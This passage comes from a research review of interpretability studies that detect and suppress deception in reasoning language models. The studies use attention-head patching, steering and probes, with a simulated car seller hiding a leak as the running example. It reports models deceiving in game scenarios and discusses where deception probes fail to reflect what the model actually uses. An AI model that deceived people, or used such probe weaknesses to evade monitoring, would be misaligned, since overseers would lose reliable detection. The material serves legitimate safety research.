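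The researchers used attribution patching to rank the heads on examples from the card game. They tested the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and kept the smallest set that reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence by at least 50%. They then tested this set on new card-game examples and on the other games without reselecting the heads. Attribution patching is an approximation, so its errors may have led to a poor choice of heads, but they could not have inflated the final effects, which were measured by exact patching.

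If ℓ is the average log-probability of the sentence's tokens, the reduction is

reduction = 100 × (1 − e^(ℓ_patched − ℓ_original))

A 50% reduction therefore halves the typical probability of each token. The probability of a whole 12-token sentence falls to 1/2¹², or 1/4,096, of its original value.

The table gives the percentage reduction in the card game, followed by the average for the other games. That average covers three games for Qwen-7B and four for each of the other models.

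| Model | Heads replaced | Honest continuation | Random heads | Random heads, same layers | Deceptive donors | Deceptive direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 57.6 / 52.8 | 10.4 / 12.6 | 12.4 / 12.8 | 32.5 / 18.7 | 6.3 / 10.8 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 53.2 / 48.2 | 13.6 / 11.4 | 9.1 / 10.4 | 34.3 / 20.6 | 6.4 / 6.6 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 45.5 / 30.7 | 2.5 / 3.1 | 3.8 / 4.7 | 34.2 / 21.0 | 4.4 / 1.1 |
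| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 75.4 / 77.3 | 27.9 / 28.8 | 25.2 / 31.4 | 67.1 / 69.1 | 21.1 / 50.6 |

The last four columns are controls. Two apply the honest patch to random heads, chosen either from the whole model or from the same layers as the selected heads. The "deceptive donors" control keeps the selected heads but replaces their activations with an average from ten deceptive sentences in unrelated traces. The "deceptive direction" control adds the average difference between deceptive and honest sentences from unrelated traces, which should push the model towards deception.

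The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones. The information they carry is harder to identify, because the deceptive donors also made the deceptive sentence much less likely. Merrill and Srivastava attribute this to the measure, which is the likelihood of one exact sentence, while the donors come from sentences worded differently. But the honest continuation is also worded differently, so the same explanation applies to part of its effect.

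The evidence that honesty matters is therefore the gap between the honest continuation and the deceptive donors. In the other games, this gap is 34 points for Qwen-7B and 28 for Qwen-14B, both more than three standard errors if the errors are independent. It is 10 points for Llama-8B and 8 for GPT-OSS-20B, both less than two standard errors.

Merrill and Srivastava chose heads based on how the heads responded to honest continuations, which may also have widened the gap. A closer control would use a second deceptive continuation of the same text that expresses the same decision in different words. The researchers did not run this control or report whether the patch made the honest sentence more likely.

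The reductions are largest in GPT-OSS-20B, but the evidence that they depend on honesty is also weakest there. The deceptive donors reproduced almost the whole effect, and the push towards deception lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence by 50.6% in the other games. These 128 heads seem to be sensitive to many kinds of change.

### From one sentence to the final act

Making a sentence unlikely may not change what the model does. In the car sale, if a patch suppressed "I'll tell him I've never seen a leak", the model could write "Best not to bring it up" instead. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that their patching experiments target the deceptive sentence, not the behaviour that follows.

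In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), swapping whole hidden states during reasoning often changed which answer the model mentioned next. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The researchers ran this exploratory test after a planned steering experiment had failed its own checks.

Merrill and Srivastava measured the final act in a steering experiment on R1-Distill Qwen-7B. They subtracted the average deceptive activation from the average honest one at the heads selected in the card game, and added the difference at twice its normal strength. They started steering just before the juncture and stopped after 50 tokens, and the model finished its reasoning without steering.

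Steering lowered the average deception rate from 63.0% to 51.9%, and the rate fell in all five games. If steering had no effect, this would happen by chance about once in 32 attempts. But the experiment used only ten starting points per game, all chosen for their high deception rates, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The paper calls the result a lower bound on what stronger steering could achieve, because the model can commit to deception again once steering stops. Stronger steering might also damage the replies, and the paper does not report whether the steered replies stayed coherent.

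None of these interventions tests the features that Merrill and Srivastava used for detection. Their classifiers used final-layer hidden states and summaries of attention across all heads, whereas the interventions changed the output of a few selected heads. A final-layer hidden state may indicate a commitment, but the model uses it only to choose the next token, so changing it could affect later reasoning only by changing that token.

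### Probes that find unused directions

The way researchers train a probe can also lead it to a direction that the model does not use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why this happens when a probe predicts a number and its training has no penalty on large weights. They split the hidden states into directions that vary independently of each other. On each one, the probe's weight is

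w = (covariance with the target) / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, λ is 0, so a direction with a tiny variance can get a large weight.

Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. The model uses one direction, which has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the target, so its weight is 1/4. Another direction has a variance of only 0.0001 and no real relation to the target. Its covariance with the target will typically be around 0.0001 by chance, which gives it a weight of 1, four times as large. With λ = 100, the unrelated direction's weight falls to about 0.01, while the useful direction keeps almost all of its weight.

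A useless direction of this kind barely affects the probe's predictions, because the hidden states hardly vary along it. But it makes up most of the probe's direction, so steering along the probe's direction mostly changes the hidden states in a way that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts about people born in the twentieth century. They trained probes to predict the birth year from the hidden state at the end of each name. To test a direction, they copied the component along it from one person's hidden state to another's and checked whether the predicted decade moved towards the first person's. They also trained a direction on the results of such interventions, with no prediction objective.

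| Direction | Error in reading the year | Error after intervention | Angle to direction trained on interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Probe with penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The probe without a penalty predicted the year most accurately, but intervening on its direction did not measurably reduce the error, which was 13.7 with or without the intervention. Intervening on either of the other two directions roughly halved the error, so even these gave only partial control.

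Testing the probe on new names would have revealed a problem, because its reading error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. A similar test would have missed the problem in a small transformer trained on sequences with a known statistical structure. The probe without a penalty was still about ten times as accurate as the penalised probe on new sequences, yet steering with it barely changed the output. This case is extreme, however, because a single direction held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight and had a variance of around 10⁻¹⁸, which may be little more than rounding error.

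The theory does not cover logistic probes with yes-or-no labels, which most studies of commitment and deception use. A penalty also does not guarantee a useful direction. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by testing interventions, and setting it too high made control worse on Llama. The direction trained on interventions is also an imperfect standard. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) warns that a learned direction can produce effects through attention that replacing the whole hidden state does not.

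### Moving reasoning into a direct answer

Patching can also provide the labels for a probe. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, gave two models 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and another for only the answer. They copied the hidden states from the reasoning tokens, one at a time, over the last prompt token's state in the answer-only run. If the model then answered correctly, they labelled the copied state "recovering", and otherwise "failed".

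On average, 17% of the states were recovering in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Linear probes separated them from failed states on new questions with average AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80. Earlier states recover the answer more often, so a probe could partly succeed by detecting position. But when Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among states at the same position, control probes reached only 0.55 and 0.53. They did not compare the probes with a text baseline, which would have been useful because the reasoning near a recovering state may already contain the answer.

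They then averaged the recovering states for each question and subtracted half the average of the failed states. Rotating the answer-only run's hidden state to point in the resulting direction had a large effect.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Qwen 2.5 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Rotated towards the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
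| Rotated towards the average of its failed states | 9% | 16% |
| Rotated towards the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

The comparison with written reasoning is uneven because the researchers needed the correct answers to label the states and tested an average of about 200 states per question. If the correct answer is "True", any state that makes the model output "True" counts as recovering, even if the state contains no solution.

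Results on true-or-false logic expressions suggest that the directions were specific to particular answers. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy, but Llama scored 100% with the question's own direction and 7% with the average of the failed states, so the two directions apparently pushed it towards opposite answers. Answer-specific directions would tend to cancel out when averaged over a task, which could explain why the average direction did not help.

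The arithmetic results are harder to explain this way. On multi-step problems, Llama's accuracy rose from near zero to 82%, and the model wrote short calculations before answering. The direction may have helped it start the right calculation.

States that can recover the correct answer also occur in reasoning that ends in a wrong one. When both prompts had failed, the question's own direction led to the correct answer for 64% of questions in Llama and 70% in Qwen. A hidden state may therefore be capable of producing an answer that the model does not give. In the car sale, a state copied from the seller's reasoning might make another run disclose the leak, even though the seller conceals it in the original run. A probe for such states would detect what they can produce in another run rather than what the model has committed to.

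### Prediction without control, and control without prediction

The probe without a penalty predicts the birth year but does not control the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds the same mismatch within probes by splitting their directions into sparse features. Removing features that both the probe and the model used often changed the model's output, while removing those that only the probe used mainly changed the probe's score. In the car sale, a feature that only the probe uses might reflect the decision without affecting any later layer. It could still be a useful warning as long as it occurred with the decision, but removing it would not make the seller honest.

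Steering a direction can also change behaviour that the direction does not predict. Suppose a direction represents the seller's goal of closing the sale, and every prompt sets that goal, so the direction is equally strong before honest and deceptive replies. Its AUROC for predicting concealment would be 0.5, yet weakening it might make the model disclose the leak much more often. That would show that the goal influences concealment, but not that the direction tracks a commitment to conceal.

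Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both mismatches in a model that counts objects in images. In the middle layers, changing the hidden states at the objects' positions affected the count, even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from those positions, but changing the states there had no effect. Similarly, in Luikham's deception experiments, the best steering direction came from a token where probes could barely predict spontaneous deception.

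The best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for steering it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a range of directions in three models, holding the side effects of steering constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference between the two groups' averages than the best probe was.

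Adding a probe's direction to a hidden state can change more than the feature the probe detects, because a probe can use one part of the state to cancel noise in another. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is the amount of talk about oil, plus 1 if the model will hide a leak, and the second is only the amount of talk about oil. Subtracting the second from the first detects concealment perfectly, so the best probe direction is (1, −1). If talk about oil is equally common in both groups, the difference between their averages is (1, 0). Adding this difference would change only the first number, while adding the probe direction would also change how much talk about oil the state represents.

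The weights of the probes that Mehrafarin and Konstas trained also differed from a direction almost identical to the difference in averages, with a median cosine of only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. The researchers did not steer with the probe weights, so it is unknown how well that would have worked.

An average difference can also fail if the individual differences point in different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that, across 36 datasets, steering worked best when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. If hiding a leak and bluffing about cards changed the hidden state in unrelated ways, a direction averaged over both might have little effect on either.
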